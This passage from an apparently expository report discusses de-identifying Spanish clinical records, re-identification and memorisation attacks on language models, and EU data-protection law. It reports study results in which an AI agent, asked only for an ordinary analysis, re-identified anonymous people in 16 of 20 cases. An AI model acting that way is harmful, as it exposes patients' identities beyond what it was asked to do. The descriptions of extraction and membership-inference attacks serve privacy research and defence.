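CARMEN-I made a harder test possible because its documents are real. They are written in Spanish, Catalan or a mixture, and come from the records of patients admitted with COVID-19 between March 2020 and March 2022. Lima-López and colleagues trained one model on the MEDDOCAN reports and another on CARMEN-I, then tested both on CARMEN-I documents that were in neither training set. The table gives each model's recall.

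| Identifier | Trained and tested on MEDDOCAN | Trained on MEDDOCAN, tested on CARMEN-I | Trained and tested on CARMEN-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 97.2% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Patient's age | 99.0% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Date | 99.8% | 85.7% | 96.8% |
| Hospital | 93.1% | 57.6% | 100% |
| Staff name | 99.2% | 20.7% | 96.6% |

The model trained on case reports missed almost four in five staff names in real records. It did no worse on the Catalan and bilingual documents, so Catalan does not explain the misses. The more likely cause is the artificial layout of the training material. MEDDOCAN has almost exactly two staff names per report, which suggests that the names appeared in regular positions that a model could learn.

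Training on local records recovered most of the lost performance, but the figures in the last column probably overstate how well the model works. CARMEN-I has no label for patients' names, so its scores do not measure how well the model would find the most important identifier. A hospital that wants to train on its whole archive would also have to include documents that the CARMEN-I team mostly left out. The team used software to find and discard documents with personal details that would be hard to anonymise, and included only five progress notes, partly because such notes may contain more sensitive information.

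In a study from Málaga, *Named Entity Recognition for de-identifying Spanish electronic health records*, Moreno-Barea, López-García and colleagues (2025) trained models on 599 real clinical cases. The best model had a similar recall, 0.954, when it had to mark exactly the right words. At around 95% recall, four in ten of the invented hospital's reports would still contain a direct identifier.

Scores also fall in the other direction, from real records to artificial ones. In *De-identifying Spanish medical texts*, a model trained on radiology reports had an F1 of 96% for institutions on radiology reports but 1% on MEDDOCAN. For dates, its F1 fell from 96% to 80%. The two collections may define an institution differently, which would explain part of the larger drop but hardly all of it. The problem is not specific to Spanish. Burkin cites a model trained on one set of American notes that found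 only 39% of the names in another, where simple dictionary tools found 97%. A hospital that buys software because of its published score therefore needs to annotate a sample of its own reports and test the software on them.

### What language models add

Large language models ought to transfer better, because a hospital can describe in plain words what it wants them to find. No published study seems to have tested this on real Spanish or Catalan notes. The closest evidence is on Brazilian Portuguese. In *Guardians of the data*, a smaller fine-tuned model did best on synthetic text, but GPT-4o did best on real medical records. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 language models on 87 clinical tasks, 14 of them in Spanish. Models with downloadable weights could match commercial ones, and 91 of the 95 improved when the prompt included worked examples. The overall scores average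 results from tasks as different as triage and billing, so they do not measure how many names a model would miss.

The English tests are more informative. Palacios and colleagues gave eight language models 100 notes from a children's cancer service, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. Stanford's TiDE, an older purpose-built system, reached 75.9% recall, though the researchers had switched off the list of known patient details it normally uses.

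Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were local ones, mostly abbreviations and building names. Naming these categories in the prompt reduced the number of missed local identifiers to 13. Overall recall rose to 97.5%, but precision fell to 80.7% because the model also removed more clinical content. A stronger model alone might not solve this problem, since it would still have to know that three capital letters stand for a particular hospital.

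The same experiment raised doubts about recall figures in general. The models removed 414 passages that the human annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers. The researchers then reannotated the ten notes with the largest disagreements and added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Those notes were the worst cases, but they show that a recall of 98% can mean 98% of the identifiers that annotators noticed, which may not be all of them.

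Burkin's experiment is closer to what the invented hospital could do, because all the software ran on one workstation and no text had to leave the building. It combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes, and the open-weight language model Gemma 4. The version designed for high recall found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes and 95.3% of those in the discharge summaries. Burkin counted an identifier as found even if the software caught only part of it, so these figures somewhat overstate the software's performance. In the nursing notes, only a little over half of what the software removed was actually an identifier.

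Burkin used a language model instead of paid reviewers to check the identifiers it had helped to find, and the model rejected about a quarter of the genuine ones.

### Recognising patients from what remains

Even perfect detection of identifiers would leave the nurse's fire and her rare disease in the report. Several research groups have tried to measure how much such details reveal by removing the identifiers from text and testing whether a model could still link it to a person.

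Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, used three de-identification tools to mask notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They then trained a model to match each masked note to the right patient in a database of several thousand. The model still matched 9% of the notes correctly after the most effective tool had masked everything it detected.

That figure overstates the danger from the story alone. The tool may have missed some direct identifiers, and the researchers deliberately chose notes with a lot of identifying information near the beginning. The model was also trained on the hospital's own records, which few outsiders could obtain. The result is most relevant to attacks by an insider, or by a thief who has stolen both the masked notes and part of the patient database.

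Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used a larger set of 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone. After removing identifiers with a common tool, they trained a small language model to guess six facts from each note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. They then picked a random patient from those in the hospital's population who matched the guesses. At best this found the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for every fact.

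The medical content helped the model predict where a patient lived. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 58.6 at predicting a patient's borough from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the de-identified note and 82.8 from the original note. Removing the identifiers therefore made little difference to the model's predictions.

Jiang and colleagues point out that 0.34% of a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of American hospital records, would be about 170 people. They regard the rate as a conservative estimate because a real attacker could also search social media. But they assumed that the attacker had a database of every patient. More than 99% of the guesses were wrong, and the method gave no way to tell which were right, so under the EDPB's draft the correct guesses would not count against anonymity. The experiment is therefore better evidence that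 de-identified notes keep information about identity than that most patients in them are legally identifiable.

Language-model agents can also look for evidence that a guess is right. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the Netflix ratings and the AOL search logs. In the Netflix test, an agent received two inexact film ratings and had to find the matching customer among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the specialised method from the original research. The advantage depended on the model, as Claude 4.5 succeeded only 53.3% of the time.

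The AOL test resembles the nurse's situation more closely, because the agent had only free text and the open web. The researchers removed search histories in which users had searched for their own names, then selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identity the researchers could confirm from public sources. The 40 histories were unusually rich in clues, so the one-in-four rate can't be applied to ordinary users, still less to patients. But a discharge report also contains many clues about one person's life, and the agent worked without software written specially for the task.

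Ko and colleagues also built artificial cases in which the user asked for an ordinary analysis without mentioning identities. Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymous material to the right individual in 16 of 20 cases. An engineer at the invented hospital who asked an agent to study unusual cases could therefore learn the nurse's name without wanting to. A system prompt about privacy suppressed this behaviour, but the agent then performed somewhat worse on the task.

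Hospitals can use such attacks to test their own documents. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) proposes running re-identification models during de-identification to find the documents that need more work before anyone else sees them. This would probably catch the nurse's report sooner than another search for names would.

### What de-identification costs the model

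Patients' names contribute little to a medical model, so removing them should do little harm to its performance. Early Swedish experiments support this. In 2022 Thomas Vakili, Hercules Dalianis and colleagues trained language models on hospital records after software had either deleted every sentence containing an identifier or replaced the identifiers with surrogates. On six clinical tasks, these models did no worse than one trained on the unaltered records. The group later pseudonymised the fine-tuning data as well, and again reported that the data remained useful.

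Those models sorted text or extracted facts from it. Masking can do more harm to a model that writes discharge summaries, because a model trained on masked reports may write the placeholder NAME where the patient's name belongs. *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (2022) concludes that the best technique depends on the task.

Some direct evidence suggests that masks can worsen a model's performance. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) describes a model trained on American notes in which markers replaced the identifiers. It was no better than a general model at finding identifiers in text with realistic surrogates, and the researchers thought the uniform markers were a likely reason. In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025), training on notes refilled with realistic false details improved a multilingual model, although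 poor replacements could make results worse. Both studies tested how well models detect identifiers, the task most likely to suffer from masks, so the effect on a summarising model may be smaller.

Mistaken removals are probably more harmful than correct ones. *TIDE 2.0* mentions a review in which physicians found that most false detections changed a note's clinical meaning. Surrogates also make the damage harder to see. A reader would notice a missing word before "mask", but "Molina mask" looks like unfamiliar equipment. The invented hospital's model would learn the term and might use it.

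Correctly placed surrogates can also distort a report's medical content. In the nurse's report the sister became a cousin, which matters if the disease runs in families. The CARMEN-I software replaces relatives in a similar way, and Lima-López and colleagues warn that it might leave an 85-year-old living with grandparents. They advise against using the corpus for clinical research, since its ages, dates and places are false. To keep reports more accurate for training a summariser, the hospital could leave family relationships unchanged and move ages by only a year or two, but each of these choices makes the patient slightly easier to recognise.

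### The legal status of de-identified reports

For the invented hospital, de-identified reports are still personal data, because the hospital could match most of them to the originals it keeps. Better software would not change this, so the hospital still needs a legal ground and a health-data exception to train on them.

The reports may not even qualify as pseudonymised, since a colleague who remembers the fire can recognise the nurse without the hospital's files. To count pseudonymisation as a safeguard against such readers, the hospital has to rewrite her report or leave it out.

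An outside research institute has neither the originals nor the list of surrogates, so under the relative approach the reports could be anonymous in its hands. Whole discharge reports will seldom be anonymous even then. At the recall levels measured on Spanish records, thousands of reports would still contain a direct identifier, and patients with rare diseases or newsworthy accidents would remain recognisable even without one. Unless the institute can separate such reports from the rest, the EDPB would treat the whole file as personal data.

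The hospital could reduce the risk of re-identification by sending less. Radiology reports usually contain less sensitive information than discharge reports, and short extracts reveal less than a whole history. The CARMEN-I team split long reports into sections partly to make it harder to reconstruct a patient's history. The hospital could also leave out rare diseases, have clinicians read what remains, and run a re-identification test with current language models. If it let the institute work only on a closed system without internet access, fewer people could compare the reports with outside information. Together, these measures might make a small, carefully chosen collection anonymous for the institute. They would be expensive for 100,000 full reports, and a model trained only on the safest reports might be poor at summarising complicated stays.

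CARMEN-I's creators describe their documents as anonymised, and the clinicians' review supports that description better than software alone could. The review does not settle whether the documents are legally anonymous, which no court or authority seems to have considered. Users must sign an agreement to maintain the anonymisation before they download the corpus, but under the EDPB's draft a contract cannot make documents anonymous if readers could still recognise a patient in them.

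## Whether a trained model contains personal data

The weights of a language model may hold patients' data, but they are only numbers, so nobody can look for a patient in them as a user of CARMEN-I can in its documents. If the invented hospital's fine-tuned model can reproduce the nurse's discharge report, the hospital keeps her data for as long as it keeps the model, even if it deletes the report. Anyone who receives the model may receive her data too. If the weights hold only general medical patterns, the hospital could share the model much as it would share a textbook.

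### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Training lowers the model's penalty on each report. The model can do this by learning patterns that hold for many patients, for example that breathless patients often need oxygen, or by memorising the particular content of one report. Suppose the general model gives the nurse's rare disease a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the words "a 47-year-old nurse from Riudolmos with", and fine-tuning raises this to 1 in 2. The penalty on the disease's name then falls from 9.2 to 0.7. No medical pattern links nurses from Riudolmos to this disease, so the model almost certainly learned the link from her report.

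Extraction means getting a model to output its training data, often by prompting it with the words that preceded that data in the original text. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or something close to it, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on that record.

The simplest membership attack uses the penalty, which is usually lower on training data than on new data. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 proof by Yeom and colleagues that connects the attack to overfitting. Suppose penalties range from 0 to 1, and the attacker guesses "member" with a probability of 1 minus the penalty. If the average penalty is 0.20 on training records and 0.35 on others, the attacker guesses "member" for 80% of the training records and 65% of the others. The attacker's advantage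 is 15 percentage points, which equals the gap between the two average penalties. A model that does equally well on patients in the training data and new patients gives this attacker no advantage on average, though individual patients may still stand out.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a more elaborate attack that uses shadow models. The attacker trains several of these models on records of their own, so they know which records each model has seen. They then train a classifier to recognise seen records from a model's confidence, and apply it to the target model. The paper uses this attack in its tests of AI agents because it runs from a command line without access to the target's internals. It also cites evidence that the attack substantially underestimates leakage, so a hospital can't conclude much if the attack fails.

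Membership in the training set can by itself disclose a disease. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who shows that a man's record was used also shows that he has HIV. Membership in the invented hospital's 100,000 mixed reports would reveal only that the nurse had been an inpatient there. An attacker who already has her whole discharge report would learn little more from the attack. The attack is more dangerous if the attacker can detect her with something less revealing, such as a referral letter.

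### What researchers have recovered from clinical models

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) was the first well-known test on hospital notes, and its results were fairly reassuring. The researchers trained BERT, a small model that learns by filling in blanks, on 1.2 million notes from the American collection MIMIC-III. MIMIC-III has no real names, so they inserted invented ones for 27,906 patients. They then gave the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the diagnosis, and ranked the possible diagnoses by how well they fitted.

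The researchers measured success with the AUC, which here is the probability that a diagnosis the patient had was ranked above one the patient did not have. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.614, but ranking diagnoses by how common they were gave 0.926. Inserting the patient's name into every sentence before training barely changed the model's result. They also tried to detect whether a name had appeared in the training notes, and did no better than chance.

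The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because only 0.3% of the sentences contained a patient's surname and models built to generate text might memorise more than BERT. When they made BERT generate text anyway, the results were inconclusive. In generated sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had the condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a BERT not trained on the notes. But the figure was only 4.2% for the version trained with names in every sentence, which should have leaked the most.

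Larger models that write text memorise clinical notes. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, prompted models with 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether the reply contained 30 consecutive tokens from the original. For MIMIC-III notes, the medical model Me-LLaMA had a match rate of 15.3%, compared with 0.1% for the general model Llama 2. Size is unlikely to explain this 150-fold difference, although Me-LLaMA was the larger model and larger models memorise more.

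Some memorised text is harmless. Of 800 matching passages that the researchers examined from another medical model, 192 were the same website disclaimer. More worryingly, when they fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to help diagnose diseases, the models regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the American legal category that includes names and dates. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and stigmatised diagnoses.

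Later training may not remove what a model has memorised. After fine-tuning on new tasks, models retained up to 87% of the content they had memorised in an earlier stage of medical training.

The passage-matching tests assume an attacker who already has part of the record, but the nurse's neighbour knows only a few facts about her. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). They tried to predict infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental-health conditions using EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded hospital entries instead of text. With only demographic details, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.75 with the first 50 codes from a patient's record, excluding any that directly concerned the condition.

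Much of that improvement may come from medical knowledge rather than memorisation. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, given little information about a 48-year-old except a history of falls, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. The researchers checked such cases by changing the patient's age and seeing whether the prediction disappeared. This is a rough test, because the risk of many diseases varies with age. Comparing the predictions with those for similar patients outside the training data would separate memorisation from medical knowledge more clearly.

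Membership inference has had mixed success on clinical models. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test patients. Nemecek and colleagues tested Llemr, which answers questions about patient histories, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others, and got an AUC of 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs, the attack caught 1.46% of the training pairs. A flagged pair would therefore have a 59% chance of being in the training data if half of the attacker's candidates were, and a 14% chance if one in ten were. Paraphrasing the questions and answers made almost no difference, so the attacker would not need the exact wording.

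A newer attack did better by focusing on the words that are hardest for a model to predict and comparing the model's confidence with that of a second model. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.73 for this attack on two small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on Asclepius, a collection of synthetic clinical notes, but only 0.57 on the older GPT-2. These figures are averages over a whole dataset, and a patient as unusual as the nurse may be much easier to detect than the average patient.

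### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, says that it does not and that authorities have to decide case by case.

A model is anonymous if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Both likelihoods must be judged in light of all the means reasonably likely to be used. Some models fail this test by design, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

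A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use. But the EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model and the possibility that the model is disclosed unintentionally. A hospital therefore can't make a model anonymous just by filtering its chat answers, because a filter may keep a nurse's name out of an answer but doesn't change the model's weights.

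The EDPB expects a developer who claims anonymity to be able to prove it. Ideally, the documentation includes:

- any impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary, and the data protection officer's advice;
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, with the risks they address and the sources of the training data;
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, and its effect on the model;
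- reports on who tested the model, when and how, with the results;
- what the developer told users of the model, or the people in the data, about the remaining risks.

If an authority cannot confirm from these documents that the measures worked, it can find a breach of the accountability principle. The tests should cover attacks including regurgitation of training text, membership inference and attempts to reconstruct records. Passing them is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested.

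The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 treat both AI models and synthetic data as data that represent correlations in the original information. Under the draft, a model fails the No Inference criterion if someone can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person by prompting it.

The draft's comparison of outputs with and without one person's data works well for models. The hospital could train one model on all its reports and another on all except the nurse's, then ask both about a 47-year-old nurse from Riudolmos. If her disease appears only in the first model's answer, that answer depends on her report. Repeating this for every patient would take 100,001 models, so in practice the hospital would have to compare a model's answers about patients in its training data with its answers about similar patients who were left out.

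### The Hamburg authority's argument

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data-protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the DPA argued that language models store no personal data. It concluded that keeping a model on a server is therefore not processing, and that people's rights of access, correction and erasure apply only to the inputs and outputs of the surrounding system. It noted that the Danish DPA had similarly compared a model to a statistical report.

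A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how such tokens relate to each other. Hamburg's main argument is that neither the tokens nor these relationships refer to anyone, whereas the identifiers in the CJEU's cases, such as Scania's vehicle numbers, do.

This argument would also apply to an ordinary computer file, whose individual bits refer to nobody. The EDPB answers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Hamburg objects to the comparison with encryption because a key restores an encrypted text completely, while nothing can restore a whole training set from a model. That is true, but the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so a model that had lost 99% of the hospital's reports but could still supply the nurse's diagnosis would contain information about her.

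The Hamburg authority's argument about effort is stronger. It says extraction takes expertise and money, may be illegal in Germany, and can only be confirmed by comparing the output with the training data, which outsiders rarely have. A plausible diagnosis in the output might be invented or match a patient's by coincidence. The EDPB's rule on guesses that an attacker cannot confirm supports part of this argument.

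But the hospital does have the training data, and the nurse's neighbour may know enough to confirm an answer. Coincidence also can't explain why Me-LLaMA reproduced so much more of its training notes than Llama 2 did. No attack is needed if an ordinary question brings out a patient's details.

Not all German authorities shared Hamburg's view. In October 2024 the authority in Baden-Württemberg said that numerically coded data could identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone using a given application is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt. This fits the relative approach that the CJEU later adopted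 in *EDPS v SRB*, and it is more convincing than a rule that every model contains personal data or that none does.

Deciding case by case leaves organisations uncertain. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations had hoped for practical solutions and are only "partway there". The EDPB gives no figure for an insignificant likelihood, and a hospital can't prove that every future attack will fail. A Spanish hospital should still follow the EDPB rather than the Hamburg authority, because the EDPB's opinion is addressed to all the national authorities, including the AEPD.

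### Models trained unlawfully

If the Hamburg data protection authority is right that large language models do not store personal data, a hospital can lawfully use one even if its developer had no legal ground for training it. Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion, whether the hospital can do so depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it.

| The model after unlawful training | Consequence according to the EDPB |
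|---|---|
| It contains personal data, and the developer uses it | An order to delete the data also prevents their later use. Otherwise the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. |
| It contains personal data, and another organisation uses it | That organisation must make an appropriate check of whether the training was lawful, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. |
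| It is anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the original breach should not affect its use. The GDPR still applies to new personal data that users enter. |

A hospital that buys a model can't rely entirely on the supplier's assurance. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires a declaration that covers compliance with data-protection law, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

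An authority can fine the developer, restrict its processing or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. If erasing only part of the dataset is impossible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. National law can be stricter. Under Italy's data-protection code, for instance, data processed in breach of the rules cannot be used.

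The rule for anonymous models could reward a developer who trains a model unlawfully, anonymises it and keeps the benefit. The EDPB responds that authorities can still penalise the original training, and that claiming a model is anonymous is not enough. In an April 2025 webinar, the EDPB secretariat described the standard for anonymity as high (EDPB, 2025). The EDPB's opinion does not analyse the separate ban on using health data, so it settles less for hospitals than for most other developers.

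### Differential privacy

A hospital can reduce memorisation by removing identifiers before training, deleting duplicate passages and stopping training before the model fits the training reports too closely. Differential privacy, unlike these measures, guarantees a limit on what the model reveals about any one patient.

With D and D′ again standing for the hospital's dataset and a copy without one patient, a training procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible resulting models:

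P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Under the formula, including the nurse's reports can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If both ε and δ were zero, the model would learn nothing from any patient's reports.

If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the nurse was in the training data, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), ignoring δ.

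| ε | e^ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | over 99.9% |

A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little. δ also has to be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of patients. With 100,000 patients, a procedure that always published one randomly chosen patient's report would satisfy the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000.

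The usual training method works as follows:

1. The software picks a random group of patients and calculates each patient's gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would lower the penalty on that patient's reports.
2. It shrinks ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. It adds the gradients together and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
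4. It divides by the intended group size, updates the weights and repeats, keeping track of the total ε.

Clipping prevents any one patient from moving the total by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. If C is 1 and the nurse's unusual report produces a gradient of length 20, clipping shortens the gradient to length 1, which removes 95% of the report's influence.

The noise also makes learning harder. With 1,000 patients in a group, the sum of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000C. If the hospital trains a million weights with σ = 1, the noise has a length of about √1,000,000 × C, which is also 1,000C. Noise partly cancels out over many rounds, but every round weakens the privacy guarantee. Larger groups make the noise smaller relative to the gradients, and so does training fewer weights, as QLoRA does.

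In 2021, Vinith Suriyakumar, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues tested private training on chest X-rays and on predicting patients' deaths. Accuracy fell steeply as privacy became stronger, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the private models' predictions. A summariser that starts from a capable pretrained model might lose less accuracy, but clipping will still limit what it can learn from unusual patients, who also most need protection.

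The guarantee covers only the unit the hospital chooses. If it protects single reports and the nurse has ten, her overall ε can be ten times as high. Protecting whole patients still gives almost no protection to a doctor named in 5,000 patients' reports. The EDPB gives differential privacy as an example of an effective technique, but no single measure determines whether a model is anonymous. Patient-level protection with a small ε would be strong evidence of anonymity, since it limits the difference that controllers should look for under the draft guidelines.

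### Synthetic notes and federated learning

The hospital could train a generator on its real reports, have it write 100,000 synthetic ones and share only those. The patients in them would be invented, but the generator might have memorised details about real patients, so the nurse's care-home fire and rare disease could reappear under another name. The hospital could search the synthetic reports for passages copied from the originals, but it would miss many that had been reworded. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation when they also counted close copies and paraphrases.

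Synthetic notes are therefore not anonymous by default. If the hospital trains the generator with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers the notes, because later processing of the generator's output cannot weaken it. The hospital could also use a general model that has had no access to its records, but the notes would then reflect little of its own patients and ways of writing. The Hamburg authority recommends synthetic data for fine-tuning where they are suitable, but they can reduce accuracy, as they did in the radiology experiments that compared models trained on real and synthetic reports.

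Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends each hospital the model's current weights. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and returns the changed weights. The server averages them and starts another round. Hospitals with more records usually count for more in the average.

The reports stay at the hospitals, but the weights sent to the server contain information about them. In some language models, each token has its own row of weights, and a simple training step changes only the rows for tokens in the text. If a hospital sent an update based on one report, the server could identify which words the report contained. Updates based on thousands of reports mix the words together, and a cryptographic method called secure aggregation can hide each hospital's update from the server, revealing only the combined update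 from all the hospitals.

Neither measure stops the finished model from memorising the nurse's report, so federated learning doesn't produce an anonymous model by default either. It mainly reduces the need to copy records. It also takes more coordination, and the model is often somewhat less accurate because hospitals with different patients and ways of writing change the weights in conflicting ways. Adding differential privacy would protect patients better, but its noise would reduce accuracy further.

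### Releasing the invented hospital's model

If the hospital publishes its fine-tuned weights, anyone can download them, query the model without limit and calculate the exact probabilities it assigns to any text. They can also remove any filters and keep their copies to try attacks invented later.

If the hospital offers the model only through an interface, it can return only text, limit and log the questions, and block answers that contain names. These measures make attacks that need exact probabilities harder. A neighbour could still type in the nurse's age, job and village and ask what was wrong with her, and a thief who stole the weights would bypass the interface.

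Before choosing, the hospital should test the model on its own patients. It could leave 5,000 patients out of training, prompt the model with the opening lines of every patient's reports, and count how often the model supplies the correct rare disease or family detail. The rate for the excluded patients shows how much the model can get right from general knowledge and the prompt alone. A higher rate for the training patients would suggest memorisation. The hospital should also try prompts that contain only what a neighbour might know.

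It should test every training report, because a sample can miss rare leaks and the EDPB requires an insignificant likelihood for every patient.

A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on whole discharge reports would probably not meet that standard if the hospital published it. Public release would be easier to defend if the hospital had trained the model with strong patient-level differential privacy, or on a small set of reports that were already anonymous. If only its own doctors need the model, the hospital can limit them to using it through an interface and treat it as personal data, protecting it as carefully as the records. It should also keep a list of the patients whose reports it used, because an order to erase some of their data could mean retraining the model.

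## When European law allows health data to be used for training

A hospital that trains a model on discharge reports it can still link to patients is processing health data. Article 9 GDPR bans this unless one of ten exceptions applies. Four could plausibly cover this hospital: explicit consent, the provision of care, public health and scientific research. Research fits its project best, but that exception applies only in combination with an EU or national law, and only if the project qualifies as research.

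### What counts as health data

Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health, including the provision of health care, that reveal information about their health status. A list of people with appointments at a dialysis unit is therefore health data even if it contains no diagnosis.

In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, the CJEU considered a German pharmacist who used Amazon to sell medicines that only pharmacies may sell but that need no prescription. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist was processing health data without his customers' explicit consent. The Court held that the names, delivery addresses and order details were health data, even though a customer might be buying for a relative, because the medicines were probably for the customer and certainty was not necessary. By the same reasoning,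 Article 9 still applies to a hospital's reports after the hospital deletes the diagnoses, as long as the lists of drugs remain and someone can still identify the patients.

The ban also applies when a report mixes sensitive data with ordinary details. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), from July 2023, concerned Facebook's collection of data about its users' activity on other websites and apps. The CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers all the data if even one item is sensitive. It makes no difference whether the company wanted the sensitive item or whether the item is correct.

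The ruling changes little for a hospital, since nearly every sentence in a discharge report concerns someone's health. It matters more to developers who train general models on text from the internet, because billions of pages will always include some posts about the writer's depression or a neighbour's cancer.

### A legal ground and an exception

Anyone relying on an exception under Article 9 also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (C-667/21), a German medical service that assesses fitness for work for health insurers had assessed one of its own employees. In December 2023 the CJEU accepted that the exception for health care, which also covers assessments of working capacity, could apply, but held that the service needed an Article 6 ground as well.

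The EDPB (2026) discusses the choice of legal ground in its draft Guidelines 1/2026 on scientific research, which it adopted on 15 April. The main options are consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest and legitimate interests. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks, so a public hospital would normally rely on the public-interest ground. That ground requires an EU or national law, but the law may authorise the hospital to do research in a field without specifying how.

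A private hospital can use the public-interest ground if such a law covers it. Otherwise it can rely on legitimate interests if it shows that its interest is lawful, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the patients' interests do not outweigh it. The EDPB thinks research often deserves significant weight in this balance, whether or not anyone profits from it. The hospital also has to consider what patients reasonably expect. It can count safeguards in its favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires, so it cannot count a mandatory impact assessment.

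### Why care does not cover product development

Article 9(2)(h) lets a hospital process health data when necessary for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services. The processing must have a basis in law or a contract with a health professional, and the people responsible for it must be bound by professional secrecy. The exception covers writing the nurse's discharge report and reading it when she returns. It probably also covers using a trained model to draft her next summary from her record.

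Training the model is harder to justify under this exception. The nurse's doctors treated her without the model, and her stay ended before the hospital thought of the project. The benefits go to later patients and, if the hospital sells the model, to its customers. The exception requires the processing to be necessary, and the CJEU interprets exceptions to the Article 9 ban strictly.

A hospital could argue that training a drafting tool for its own wards is part of managing its services, just as hospitals review old records to find out why patients come back. The argument is reasonable for a small adaptation that stays within the hospital and is supervised by staff bound by secrecy. It becomes much weaker once outside engineers join the project or the hospital offers the model to others. If any product that might improve care counted as care, the research exception would also rarely be needed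 in medicine.

### Public health

Article 9(2)(i) covers processing that is necessary for public health, such as tracking an epidemic or ensuring high standards of quality and safety in health care and medical devices. This exception also requires an EU or national law with specific safeguards. Without one, a hospital cannot use the exception to train a model that reduces errors in discharge reports, even if the project would benefit the public. The exception would suit a health authority that has a legal duty to monitor drug reactions and wants to train a model to find them in reports, but a hospital would struggle to use it for a model meant to save doctors time on typing.

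### The research exception

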